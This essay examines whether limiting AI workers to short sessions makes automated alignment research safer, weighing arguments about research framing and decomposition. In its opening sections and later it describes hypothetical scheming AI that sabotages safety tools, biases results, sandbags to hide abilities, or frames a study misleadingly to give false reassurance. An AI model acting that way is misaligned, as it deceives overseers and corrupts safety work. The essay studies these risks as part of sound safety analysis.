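# Problem framing and decomposition as the hard core of research, and what this means for short-lived AI workers

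## What is the argument, and which safety plan does it challenge?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI systems now do part of this work by writing code, running experiments and probing other models for bad behaviour. The main reason for giving them this work is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) worries that human researchers are too slow and too few for safety work to keep pace with AI-driven progress in capability.

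The obvious difficulty is that the AI doing the research may be misaligned. The worst case is scheming, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI could plant a flaw in a safety tool or bias test results. Some authors reserve the word for an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The wider definition suits this topic better, since an AI could sabotage a project whatever its reasons for behaving well in training.

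### Many workers with short lives

One response is to limit how long each AI runs. A planner chooses and frames the research questions, splits the work into bounded tasks and decides what to do with the results. Each task goes to a short-lived worker, which is an AI instance (one running copy of a model) that works for a single session, returns a result and ends. The worker keeps no memory of its own. The planner may be a person, one AI or several, and the basic plan doesn't specify which.

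A short life would make an AI worker safer partly because plotting takes time and information. A worker with four hours, one folder of files and no memory of yesterday cannot wait for a week when nobody is monitoring it, or build on a foothold it gained last month. Often it cannot tell what the project is for, so it cannot tell what sabotage would achieve.

Small tasks also produce small outputs, which a person or another AI can review. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, emphasizes tasks whose results people can check even though they could not have done the work. For example, a model could be asked to hack a given computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, which anyone could verify by looking. A model that cares only about its reward for that task has nothing to gain from sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), but a schemer might sandbag to hide what it can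 do.

The case from training is that developers who train workers only on short episodes may get workers whose aims do not reach past the session. An episode is a stretch of behaviour that ends in a score, which developers use to adjust the model. Carlsmith compares schemers with models that care only about the score for the current episode. If no AI takeover is feasible for at least six months, a model whose concerns end with a shorter episode has no reason to help prepare one, and it has a reason to expose other AIs' preparations if that would earn it more reward. Such a model will also reveal its bad dispositions when testers openly offer it a reward for bad behaviour, whereas a schemer may hold back to get a larger prize later.

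That "may" matters because how long an instance runs doesn't determine how far ahead its aims reach. Carlsmith points out that AI companies already train models on short conversations while hoping the models will care about what happens long afterward. For example, a model should refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. A model might also develop a long-term aim by accident, such as wanting nobody ever to edit the number in a database that records its reward. Developers can use a timer to end a session after four hours, but they have no similar way to limit the model's aims to those four hours.

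Finally, a short-lived worker stops by default. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by the people in charge, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a very capable system. The plan depends less on corrigibility because each worker stops before its second day, even if it would have resisted shutdown after a month.

*Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), from the research group Convergence Analysis, takes a compatible view of bounded AI, which it defines as systems whose possible effects people can limit and interrupt. It rules out using such systems to automate alignment research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to say what damage a system could do in it, but allows them for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or verify. The argument against the plan starts with the need for someone to divide the research into those subtasks.

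### A project in forty tasks

Suppose a planner has forty AI workers, each with a four-hour session, to test whether a certain training method makes a model less deceptive. That is 160 hours of AI labour. Four terms describe the planner's work. Question selection is deciding which question is worth research effort. Problem framing is deciding how to represent the question, what to measure and what would count as an answer. Decomposition is splitting the problem into tasks that workers can do separately and the planner can recombine. An interface is what one task must pass to another for the parts to fit together.

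| Decision | Kind | Who makes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| This training method deserves the 160 hours; a rival idea waits | Question selection | Planner, before any worker starts |
| "Deceptive" means stating, under pressure from a user, what the model otherwise treats as false | Framing | Planner, before any worker starts |
| The measure is the share of 1,000 test conversations that contain such a statement | Framing | Planner, before any worker starts |
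| The comparison is the same model after equally long training on ordinary text | Framing | Planner, before any worker starts |
| Eight workers write conversations, twelve train copies of the model, twelve run and score the tests, eight check the rest | Decomposition | Planner, before any worker starts |
| All conversations share a file format, and all scorers follow one rule | Interface | Planner, before any worker starts |
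| The wording of a conversation, the code for a training run, the verdict on a borderline answer | Judgement within a task | Worker, during its session |
| Whether the results settle the question, and what to try next | Use of results | Planner, after the workers end |

Now suppose the method teaches the model to mislead people by leaving things out instead of stating falsehoods. All forty workers do flawless work, the measured rate of deception falls, and the planner reports success, although the model is as deceptive as before. The mistake is in the definition of deception, which no worker was assigned to question.

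The workers' own decisions are not trivial either. If the twelve scorers treat evasive answers differently, the comparison becomes less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues make the same observation about automated testing of models, where tasks that look clear-cut involve many small judgement calls.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a real project much like this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, which they defined in advance as the model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. For each kind of behaviour, they also chose three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for the agents to improve on, one more benchmark that the agents never saw, and a limit of about thirty minutes of training on a single chip. Five agents started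 looking for training methods only after the researchers had made these choices.

Their scoring rule shows how much a framing decision can settle. For each benchmark they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. They then combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. The geometric mean therefore keeps an agent from scoring well while ignoring one form of deception altogether, as it could with an ordinary average.

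On all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Whether the agents' gains generalised therefore depended on the choice of benchmarks, which people made before any agent started. The agents did invent the training methods, though, and that work is not drudgery. They were also only partly short-lived. Each attempt ran in a fresh session, but each agent kept a file of what it had tried and began its next session from that file.

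### The argument in five premises

Autonomy, in what follows, is the freedom to choose aims and actions without a person approving each one. The argument then runs:

1. Most of the difficulty of research lies in question selection, problem framing and decomposition.
2. Doing these well takes great capability and wide discretion.
3. They need a planner that persists over the whole project.
4. Dangerous autonomy goes with that combination of capability, discretion and persistence.
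5. Shortening the workers' lives leaves the planner as it was.

Therefore short-lived workers add little or no safety.

No single text appears to state this whole argument. It combines claims that different people have made separately, often for other purposes.

Support for premise 1 comes from people who have watched work get divided. *AI & Humans* (2026), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, draws management lessons from the AI company Anthropic's account of building Claude Research, a system in which several AI agents share a task. According to the essay, adding workers is easy and the hard part is giving each of them something useful to do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth holds that people seldom find good new ways to divide a problem, which makes interfaces scarce. Neither claim comes close to justifying the word "most" in the premise. Justifying it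 requires asking whether posing a research question is harder than answering it, and why research problems are hard to split.

The same essay also poses a problem for premise 2. It reports from Claude Research that the best systems did not necessarily run on the best or most expensive models, but were good at breaking down and distributing tasks. If that skill does not closely track general capability, a fairly modest AI might make an adequate planner. The need for discretion is easier to defend. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Many of the workers' tasks are instead outcome-gradable, meaning that the result can be scored on an agreed measure. Nobody can score the choice of a definition of deception that way, so whoever makes the choice needs room to use judgement.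 How much of this work AI can do now bears directly on the premise, as does whether people could do the framing and splitting themselves, since then no AI would need the discretion.

Premise 3 is supported more by a scenario than by an argument. *Building AI Research Fleets* describes a future in which AI project leads pursue research objectives independently and come to human researchers with updates and requests for guidance. Such a lead would be a long-lived planner, but the scenario doesn't show that planning requires one. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research doesn't need AI with long-term goals.

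The older hypothesis of factored cognition supports the same conclusion. It holds that hard thinking can be broken recursively into small tasks that need no knowledge of the whole. In one early design, a person has about fifteen minutes to work on a question, takes notes, and may pass subquestions to other people, who see only what comes with the subquestion. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised version, a tree of people, or of imitations of them, who each answer a question by passing subquestions to further copies. Planning in such a tree is also done by asking questions. The person at the top of the deception project could ask "What should count as deception here?" and "How should we divide the work?" before asking for any experiments, and each answer would come from someone who then leaves. If research can be broken up this way, the planner does not have to be long-lived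 and premise 3 is false.

Premise 4 is closest to a view, labelled "If science then scheming", that Carlsmith reports encountering but does not endorse. On this view, any AI that does serious science at the level of top humans will scheme by default, because it must understand its own situation, plan as an agent and hold long-term goals. Premise 4 is narrower because it ties the danger to the planner's role, so a worker could be an excellent scientist and still be harmless. But premise 4 also faces the problem that how long an AI runs does not determine how far ahead its aims extend. A worker in a four-hour session could have aims that extend beyond it, and a planner that runs for six months need not want anything beyond the project, or even beyond its next approved step.

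Premise 5 looks true by definition, since the time limit applies only to workers. Yet a planner that can act on the world only through short-lived workers, with someone checking what each one returns, has fewer ways to act than a planner with a permanent staff. Whether this difference matters much depends on what risk stays with the planner and what the workers' short lives prevent. The case for premise 4 depends on the same two things.

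### No safety gained, or only a little?

The conclusion comes in two strengths, and they need different support. Let *P* be the risk that comes from the planner, *W* the risk that the workers would add if they ran for as long as they liked, and *w* the risk they add when their lives are short. The share of the total risk that the plan removes is

(*W* − *w*) / (*P* + *W*)

If the strong conclusion is right, this share is zero, so *w* must equal *W*. The five premises don't establish this even if they are all true, because they concern the planner, not what long-lived workers would do. A defender of the strong conclusion needs a sixth premise, which is hard to believe, that forty capable AIs free to run for months with growing memories would add no more danger than forty that stop after four hours.

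The weak conclusion requires only that *P* be large compared with *W*. If nine tenths of the risk comes from the planner, making the workers perfectly harmless removes only a tenth of it. This arithmetic is crude because it treats the two risks as separate, when the planner and the workers may be copies of one model and a scheming planner might do its damage through workers that don't know what they are contributing to. Still, it shows that the dispute is about the size of *P* relative to *W*. Someone who believes all five premises expects *P* to be much larger. If people do the planning, or if a relay of short-lived AIs can do it, *P* shrinks and the same time limit on workers removes a much larger share of the remaining risk.

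## Is posing a research question harder than answering it?

Premise 1 is a claim about research in general, and researchers often assert it. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) write in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that much of what makes research difficult is working out which problems are worth solving and how to frame them. Ting is an astronomer and the other two are philosophers of science. They rely on what experienced researchers report and don't try to measure the difficulty.

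Measuring it would first require settling what "hard" means. A task can be hard because few people have the skill for it, or because it takes a long time even for people who do. People also sometimes call a decision hard because the value of everything after it depends on getting it right. Suppose the planner in the imaginary deception project spent four hours writing the definition of deception. That decision was hard only in this last sense. The mistake in the definition made all 160 of the workers' hours worthless, but four hours is short by comparison, and avoiding the mistake didn't take a rare skill, since most adults know that people can mislead by leaving things out.

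### How much depends on the question

The most famous statement in favour of the premise is about importance. In *The Evolution of Physics*, the physicists Einstein and Infeld (1938) wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution," which may need only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example is the speed of light. Galileo described an experiment in which two people stand a mile apart with covered lanterns. One uncovers a lantern, the other does the same on seeing the light, and the first times the delay. Light makes the round trip in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, too short for anyone in Galileo's time to measure. Einstein and Infeld credit Galileo with formulating the problem but not with solving it.

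The example shows that a good question can be valuable long before anyone can answer it. But we can't tell from it how often this happens, because historians remember the questions that led to results and not the well-framed ones that didn't.

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi looked for a measurable effect. Their 1971 paper, reprinted in Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), describes 31 male students in their last two years at a leading art school. Each student chose from 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, an old book and a velvet hat. He arranged his choices on a second table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs. Five artists and critics, who didn't know whose drawings they were seeing, then rated each one for originality, craftsmanship and overall value.

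The researchers treated what a student did before drawing as formulating a problem and what he did afterwards as solving it. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

| What the researchers scored | Correlation with originality | Correlation with craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Before drawing: number of objects handled | 0.52 | 0.16 |
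| Before drawing: how unusual the chosen objects were | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Before drawing: how closely the student explored them | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Before drawing: combined score | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| While drawing: share of the time that passed before the final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| While drawing: changes of materials or arrangement | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| While drawing: changes to structure and content | 0.61 | 0.37 |

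Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that the judges found original. The correlation was 0.54, so the combined score accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in originality. With only 31 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. The judges also agreed poorly with one another. The reliability of a single judge's originality rating was 0.31, rising to 0.69 for the five judges together.

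Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against reading the result causally, since touching more objects doesn't make anyone original. They also left open whether the pattern holds in mathematics or science. It may not carry over to safety research, because these judges almost equated a good drawing with an original one. Their ratings for originality and overall value had a correlation of 0.90. A team testing whether a model deceives people needs a correct test, which often doesn't have to be original.

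Of the results in the table, the 0.61 for changes to structure and content fits the premise worst, because students made those changes after they had started drawing. If those changes count as formulating the problem, students were still formulating it while they were solving it. Csikszentmihalyi's later account of the study is also stronger than the published results. In the introduction to the 2014 collection, he recalls that experts preferred drawings whose final form emerged late to drawings that were recognisable from the first strokes. The nearest measure in the 1971 paper is the share of time that passed before the final structure appeared, and it had almost no relation to originality (0.08) or to overall value (0.09).

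Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation, to see whether the early differences predicted careers, and found the problem finders far more successful. Of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art. But the researchers themselves wrote in their 1976 book that problem finding alone did not ensure success, because artists also had to earn a living and win recognition from critics, as Kovar (1983) notes in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*. The wider project included women, who had outscored the men on its creativity tests. According to Csikszentmihalyi, none of those women was exhibiting eighteen years after graduation, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established.

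There is some evidence, mostly from art, that framing affects the value of the result. The argument for selecting questions carefully is based on the resources needed to answer them. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, whom Ting and colleagues quote, held that testing a hypothesis uses so much time, energy and money that economy should override every other consideration in choosing which to test. But by this argument, choosing well matters less when answers take fewer resources, and AI is reducing the resources they take. Suppose one question in ten is worth answering and nobody can tell in advance which one. A group that can answer two questions has a 19 percent chance of including a good one (1 − 0.9²). A group that can answer fifty has a chance of more than 99 percent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Answering more questions can therefore make up for poor selection, provided that someone can recognise a good result.

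Running more experiments can't make up for poor framing. Tests of fifty training methods will all mislead if they use a definition of deception that ignores omissions. Ting and colleagues also worry that research will shift towards whatever questions AI makes easy to answer.

### How long the answer takes

The classic claim about effort comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he lists what people expect of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for a proposed solution. The starting point, the goal, the steps between them and any knowledge the solver might gain along the way can all be represented in advance. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation accurately predicts the effects of those actions. Solving the problem takes a practicable amount of computation. An ill-structured problem fails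 some of these conditions. Designing a house fails nearly all of them, unless the architect uses a standard plan.

Simon thought that almost all problems in the world are ill-structured, and that people have to formalise them before a problem-solving program can start. He saw merit in the claim that people put a large part of their effort into giving a problem its structure and comparatively little into solving it afterwards, but he gave no measurements. He rejected the stronger claim that all the real work lies in the structuring, using an argument he had made earlier with his colleague Allen Newell. If that claim were right, a person who met several problems of the same type in a row would find only the first one difficult, because the structure would carry over to the rest. In practice, the later problems can still be difficult, as they are when working through a page of integrals.

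The history of the speed of light counts against the premise on this measure. Ole Rømer obtained a rough value from astronomical observations later in the seventeenth century, but Hippolyte Fizeau made the first successful measurement on Earth more than two centuries after Galileo wrote. Most of that time went into what Einstein and Infeld call a matter of experimental skill. Fizeau also replaced the second person with a mirror, and Einstein and Infeld find it surprising that Galileo missed this simplification. Galileo's formulation was good enough to keep, but his experimental design could still be improved.

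Mathematics has more extreme cases. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function that begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to complex values of *s*, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where this function equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of the zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The statement fits on one line, and generations of mathematicians understood it perfectly well without being able to prove it.

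Posing the hypothesis was not easy. Riemann had to see that a function of complex numbers could answer a question about primes, and few people alive in 1859 could have done that. But one person did it, and more than a century of work by others has not produced a proof. Famous open problems are a biased sample, as are Einstein and Infeld's examples. Open problems become famous because people can state them but can't solve them, so they make answers seem to take longer than they usually do. They still rule out a general law that posing a question takes longer than answering it.

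In sciences that depend on observation, collecting the observations can take longer than posing the question or answering it. Ting and colleagues hold that this is the main limit on discovery in modern astronomy. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO takes many years to build, and its builders know what they want to detect years before it switches on. Ting and colleagues also claim that choosing and framing problems accounts for much of the difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with their view of astronomy unless "difficulty" means skill or importance rather than time.

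The art study provides almost no evidence of how physicists or AI researchers divide their weeks, since its students were arranging objects such as a hat and a gear shift. Accounts of its timing also conflict. Sawyer writes that some students explored for as long as fifty minutes of an allotted hour, but the 1971 paper states that there was no time limit.

### Whether framing takes a rarer skill

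The mutilated chessboard is a small problem whose difficulty lies almost entirely in the representation. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off an ordinary 64-square board leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area. The problem is to determine whether they can cover the board exactly.

Placing dominoes, the natural approach, is hopeless for a person because each failed attempt rules out only that arrangement. A complete chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, so someone who has failed a hundred times on the cut board could still reasonably suspect that a solution exists.

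A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed cannot be covered by 31 dominoes. Neighbouring squares always have different colours, so each domino covers one dark square and one light square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument applies to every square board with an even number of squares along each side, which no number of trials on one board could establish.

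The puzzle fits Simon's account of theorem proving, in which a problem that is intractable in its original terms may become easy once the solver brings in knowledge from elsewhere. Asking where the next domino can go leads to an enormous search, while asking how many squares of each colour there are requires only counting. Choosing a representation is part of framing, so the puzzle supports the view that framing can be the difficult part.

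The chessboard puzzle supports the safety argument less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the person who found the colouring was solving the puzzle, not posing it. If an AI planner gave the puzzle to a short-lived worker, the worker would have to find the new representation. Second, the colouring comes with a proof that a child can check in a minute, so it would be safe to accept from an untrusted AI, but a definition of deception has no such proof. The puzzle shows that finding a representation can take insight, but choosing a definition or a measure may take quite different abilities.

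Psychologists have tested whether posing problems is a more advanced ability than solving them. In 1975 the developmental psychologist Patricia Arlin proposed that problem finding is a stage of thought beyond abstract reasoning, the highest stage in Jean Piaget's account of cognitive development. In Arlin's data, which Kovar reviews, the people who asked the best questions had all reached Piaget's highest stage, but many people at that stage did not ask good questions. If that pattern held generally, posing would require everything solving does and more, which is roughly what premise 1 needs. A 1977 replication attempt by Cropper and colleagues contradicted this pattern, classing 14 percent of those who could not solve the problems as strong problem finders. Kovar concludes that the evidence for the extra stage is uncertain.

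Simon and Csikszentmihalyi argued over the same question in 1988. The dispute was partly about BACON, a program by Simon and three colleagues that looked for equations in numerical data. It used simple rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios or products that stay constant (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Given each planet's distance from the sun and the length of its year, a program of this type can discover that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the year is the same for every planet. Csikszentmihalyi objected that BACON's programmers had chosen data they already knew contained a regularity. Someone had to decide to compare those two quantities, out of everything that could be recorded about a planet.

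Simon replied that choosing a problem is itself ordinary problem solving. When the biochemist Hans Krebs took up a new post, for example, the problem he had to solve was designing a research programme. On this view, finding a question is a search like any other, guided by rules such as using whatever advantage one has over other researchers. Csikszentmihalyi thought that finding and solving problems might need different or even opposite habits of mind, but conceded that hard evidence was "still rather scant". He did observe that many brilliant students arrive at graduate school with 17 years of training in solving problems, and that few of them can find an important new one for a thesis.

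Supervisors will recognise those students, but their difficulty may come from lack of practice rather than from posing being harder by nature. Csikszentmihalyi says elsewhere that schools teach children to solve problems set by someone else, so the students have had 17 years of practice at answering questions and very little at posing them. People who had spent those years choosing their own questions might find it easy to choose a thesis topic and impossible to pass the examinations. King lists identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things people still do better than AI, but this compares people with machines and doesn't establish that people find choosing questions harder than answering them.

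### Framing while answering

Simon's larger thesis in the 1973 paper is that no real boundary separates ill-structured problems from well-structured ones, because solvers supply structure as they work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to assign framing to one party and solving to another. Ting and colleagues cite Simon for the distinction between the two kinds of problem but leave out this argument.

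Choosing a chess move is fairly well structured if a program has a formula for scoring positions and picks the move with the best score. Playing a whole game is not, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. An architect designing a house starts with a family's needs and a budget. Working on the heating reminds the architect of requirements nobody mentioned at the start, such as keeping the house at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, and for a while the architect has a well-structured problem. Simon described this process as alternating between a solver, which works on the current problem, and a noticing mechanism, which adds constraints and goals from memory or the outside world. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, which reviews more than forty years of later research, supports Simon's view that the same principles apply to all problems,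 although they apply differently to less structured ones.

Simon found the same thing in organisations. He cites an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval staff at the top began by stating the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, which framed only part of the problem. Some fourteen departments then contributed to the final design, each adding its own requirements, and the most serious conflicts were discovered only when the drawings were nearly complete.

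If research works like this, a defender of premise 1 has to choose what counts as framing. The premise is easier to believe if every useful change of representation counts. Much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis would then be framing, as would the colouring of the chessboard and the 0.61 in the art study. But the solvers did that framing, so part of the "hard core" of research would fall inside the workers' sessions, where the time limit does apply. The safety argument needs framing to stay with the planner, which means counting only the decisions made before work starts. There is little evidence that framing in this narrower sense is most of the difficulty.

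In the deception project, a worker scoring evasive answers might be the first to notice that the model misleads people without stating anything false. If workers are allowed to report this, the framing improves during the project and no longer comes only from the planner. The planner still decides whether to change the definition of deception.

### Which sense the safety argument needs

The safety argument works only if "hard" means that the work takes rare skill. Its second premise is that choosing and framing questions takes great capability. That doesn't follow from the work being slow or important, since a modest system may be able to do either kind of work. For example, an ambulance dispatcher who writes down the wrong street can cause a death, but writing down the right one takes no unusual talent.

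If posing good questions took no more skill than the workers' own tasks, developers would have no reason to make the planner their most capable AI, and could give the role to a weaker one or to a person. Of the ways posing a question could be harder than answering it, needing rarer skill has the thinnest human evidence. That evidence consists of a puzzle in which the solver does the reframing, two developmental studies that disagree, and an observation about graduate students that has an obvious alternative explanation. This doesn't show that posing is easy, and Riemann's case suggests that the best questions in a mature field can take exceptional ability. But many useful safety projects need only a sensible question that nobody has yet had time to pursue.

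The evidence that framing is important shows how much damage a bad planner could do, whatever its skill. A scheming planner could choose a misleading definition of deception and cause 160 hours of honest work to produce false reassurance. This would take no more ability than making the same choice by mistake.

The planner's discretion doesn't depend on how hard the choices are. Simon's first condition for a well-structured problem is a definite test for any proposed solution. There is usually no such test for the choice of what to study or measure, even when the choice is easy. Premise 2 requires both great capability and wide discretion, and so far the evidence supports the discretion much better than the capability.

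## Why is it hard to split a research problem into separate tasks?

Even when a question is well framed, the planner still has to divide it among forty workers, into tasks that each fit into one session and whose results fit together afterwards. How hard this is depends on how strongly the parts of the problem affect one another, and on whether anyone can find that out before doing the work.

### What a good split achieves

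In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explains the benefit of building from stable units with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers phone often, and a watchmaker who answers has to put down what he is assembling. When Tempus does this, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the current unit.

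If the chance of a call is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus completes a watch in only about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora completes about nine units in ten. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which would still ruin him.)

When a short-lived worker's session ends, anything it has understood but not written down in a usable form is lost. A good split therefore gives each worker something it can complete, such as a tested piece of code, that the next worker can use without redoing it or knowing how it works inside.

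Hora's method requires a watch that can be built from such units. Simon calls a system with this structure "nearly decomposable". Its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature several hours later, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. Each group therefore behaves nearly independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

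A research project with this structure would be easy to divide among workers. Each would need only a short summary of what the others had found, just as one temperature reading is enough to describe a room.

Simon notes that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, yet common in nature. He uses the parable of the watchmakers to explain that complex things form much faster from stable smaller units, so most of those that have had time to evolve are built that way. Open research problems haven't been selected for this property. They may even have been selected against it, since researchers tend to solve the problems that split easily, leaving many that nobody has managed to split.

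### Finding the split is a search too

Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who gets no feedback until the door opens has to try, on average, about half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 500 in total.

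Most problems fall somewhere between these two safes. Suppose designing an experiment involves 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. Testing every combination takes up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 trials. If the choices split into two independent groups of ten, and workers can test each group on its own, they need at most 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 trials.

Now suppose that four of the choices affect both halves. Each half then has eight choices of its own, and the workers have to search those eight again for every setting of the shared four:

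2^4 × (2^8 + 2^8) = 16 × 512 = 8,192

With *k* shared choices, where *k* is even, the number of trials is 2^(11 + *k*/2). Every two additional shared choices double the work.

| Choices that affect both halves | Most trials the workers could need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 8,192 |
| 10 | 65,536 |
| 18 | 1,048,576 |

Splitting the problem saves no work if the tasks share 18 choices. If they share four, it still reduces the work by a factor of 128, so a split can be useful even when the tasks aren't fully independent.

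All of this assumes that someone already knows which choices belong together. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 choices into two groups of ten. A planner that tried the divisions one after another, at 2,048 trials each, could need 189 million trials, about 180 times as many as ignoring the structure and testing every combination.

The planner can do much better if each complete design receives a score that is the sum of what the two halves contribute. It can then change the choices one at a time and in pairs. If the effect of changing two choices together equals the sum of their separate effects, they probably belong to different halves. This takes one trial of the original design, 20 of single changes and 190 of pairs, or 211 in total. But if the only feedback is whether the complete design works, almost all of these trials would fail, and the planner would learn very little about which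 choices interact.

In the imaginary deception project, the planner gets a score for each trained model and can use the scores to see which training settings interact. But when it chooses the right definition of deception, it gets no feedback showing that the choice was right.

### Deciding what each worker doesn't need to know

Much practical thinking about dividing work comes from software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules, parts that different programmers can write separately. The program takes lines of text, makes extra versions of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. From "red brick house" it also makes "brick house red" and "house red brick".

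The usual split follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines, another makes the extra versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in turn. Parnas instead builds each module around a design decision that it hides from the others. For example, only one module contains the details of how the program stores text in memory, and the others request a letter from it by line, word and position.

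Both versions work, and the finished programs could be identical, but changing a decision takes more rewriting in the flowchart version. For example, a new way of packing letters into memory means rewriting every module in that version but only one in Parnas's. The flowchart version also has more complicated interfaces, because its modules share detailed tables whose format the programmers must agree on before they can work separately. Parnas's modules share little more than the names of the available requests and the types of information that go with them. He thought most programmers would nevertheless choose something close to the flowchart version.

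*On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (Colyer, 2016), a commentary on Parnas's paper, quotes his conclusion that starting from a flowchart is almost always a mistake. Parnas advises starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each in its own module.

The planner in the deception project divided the work by stage, which is the mistake Parnas warns about. All the workers except the twelve who train models rely on the definition of deception. If the planner later decides that misleading omissions count as deception, the other 28 workers have to start again.

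Following Parnas, the planner could give the definition to one group and have that group tell the others only whether a given reply is deceptive. That would help, but the people writing the conversations would still need to know which kind of deception the project was looking for, because a conversation designed to elicit an omission is different from one designed to elicit a lie.

Parnas's method also requires somebody to know, before the work starts, which decisions are likely to change. Parnas could list them for a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. Even then, his own version fixed the order of the rearranged lines although the other modules didn't need this, which he called a design error. Listing them is harder in research, because which decisions are likely to change often depends on what the research discovers.

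Hardware design is also hard to split up. In an online debate about factored cognition, one engineer described teams of ten people who constantly had to explain their work to one another. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a problem with a chip might come from realising that the customer needed something slightly different. He could make those connections because he knew a little about every part of the project. He expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced by a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

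### Wentworth's case that good interfaces are scarce

Wentworth made the most forceful case against factored cognition in that debate, in an essay he labelled a rant and described as less kind than his considered opinion. He draws on his experience working in and around organisations as they grew. Most of the people he met in bureaucracies were sincerely trying to help. Those at the lower levels had considerable freedom, because no instruction covers every situation and the people at the top don't have time to settle every unclear case. He concludes that large organisations work badly mainly because people rarely find new ways to divide problems neatly. Anyone who could do so reliably and at scale could make a lot of money, which suggests to him that it isn't easy.

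He applies this to HCH, the idealised tree of people who answer questions by passing subquestions to others. One of his objections is that someone who lacks background in a field cannot tell good answers from bad ones that sound impressive. Hiring a judge doesn't solve this, because a person who can't recognise an expert probably can't recognise a good judge of experts.

Another objection is that if the people one level down misunderstand what the person at the top wants, nobody further down can correct the mistake. The written question is already an imperfect substitute for what that person had in mind. Wentworth points out that this happens all the time in software companies, where programmers can build the wrong thing even after a manager explains the entire problem without dividing it.

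Wentworth argues that asking the helpers which questions to ask only moves the difficulty. To produce a complete list, the helpers would have to work out what they needed to ask, and they might delegate that problem too. Eventually somebody has to answer without delegating, and there is no particular reason to expect that person's list to be complete. The person at the top couldn't see what was missing either, because noticing that a crucial question is absent requires knowing the question.

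This is a good reason not to treat delegation as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to think it makes research worse, because a researcher working alone can also overlook a crucial question and have no way of knowing. Wentworth acknowledges that the argument applies equally to a person's own reasoning. He thinks people have to rely on their own reasoning anyway, whereas every departure from it could add new ways to miss something. Only evidence can settle whether dividing the work makes people miss more or less.

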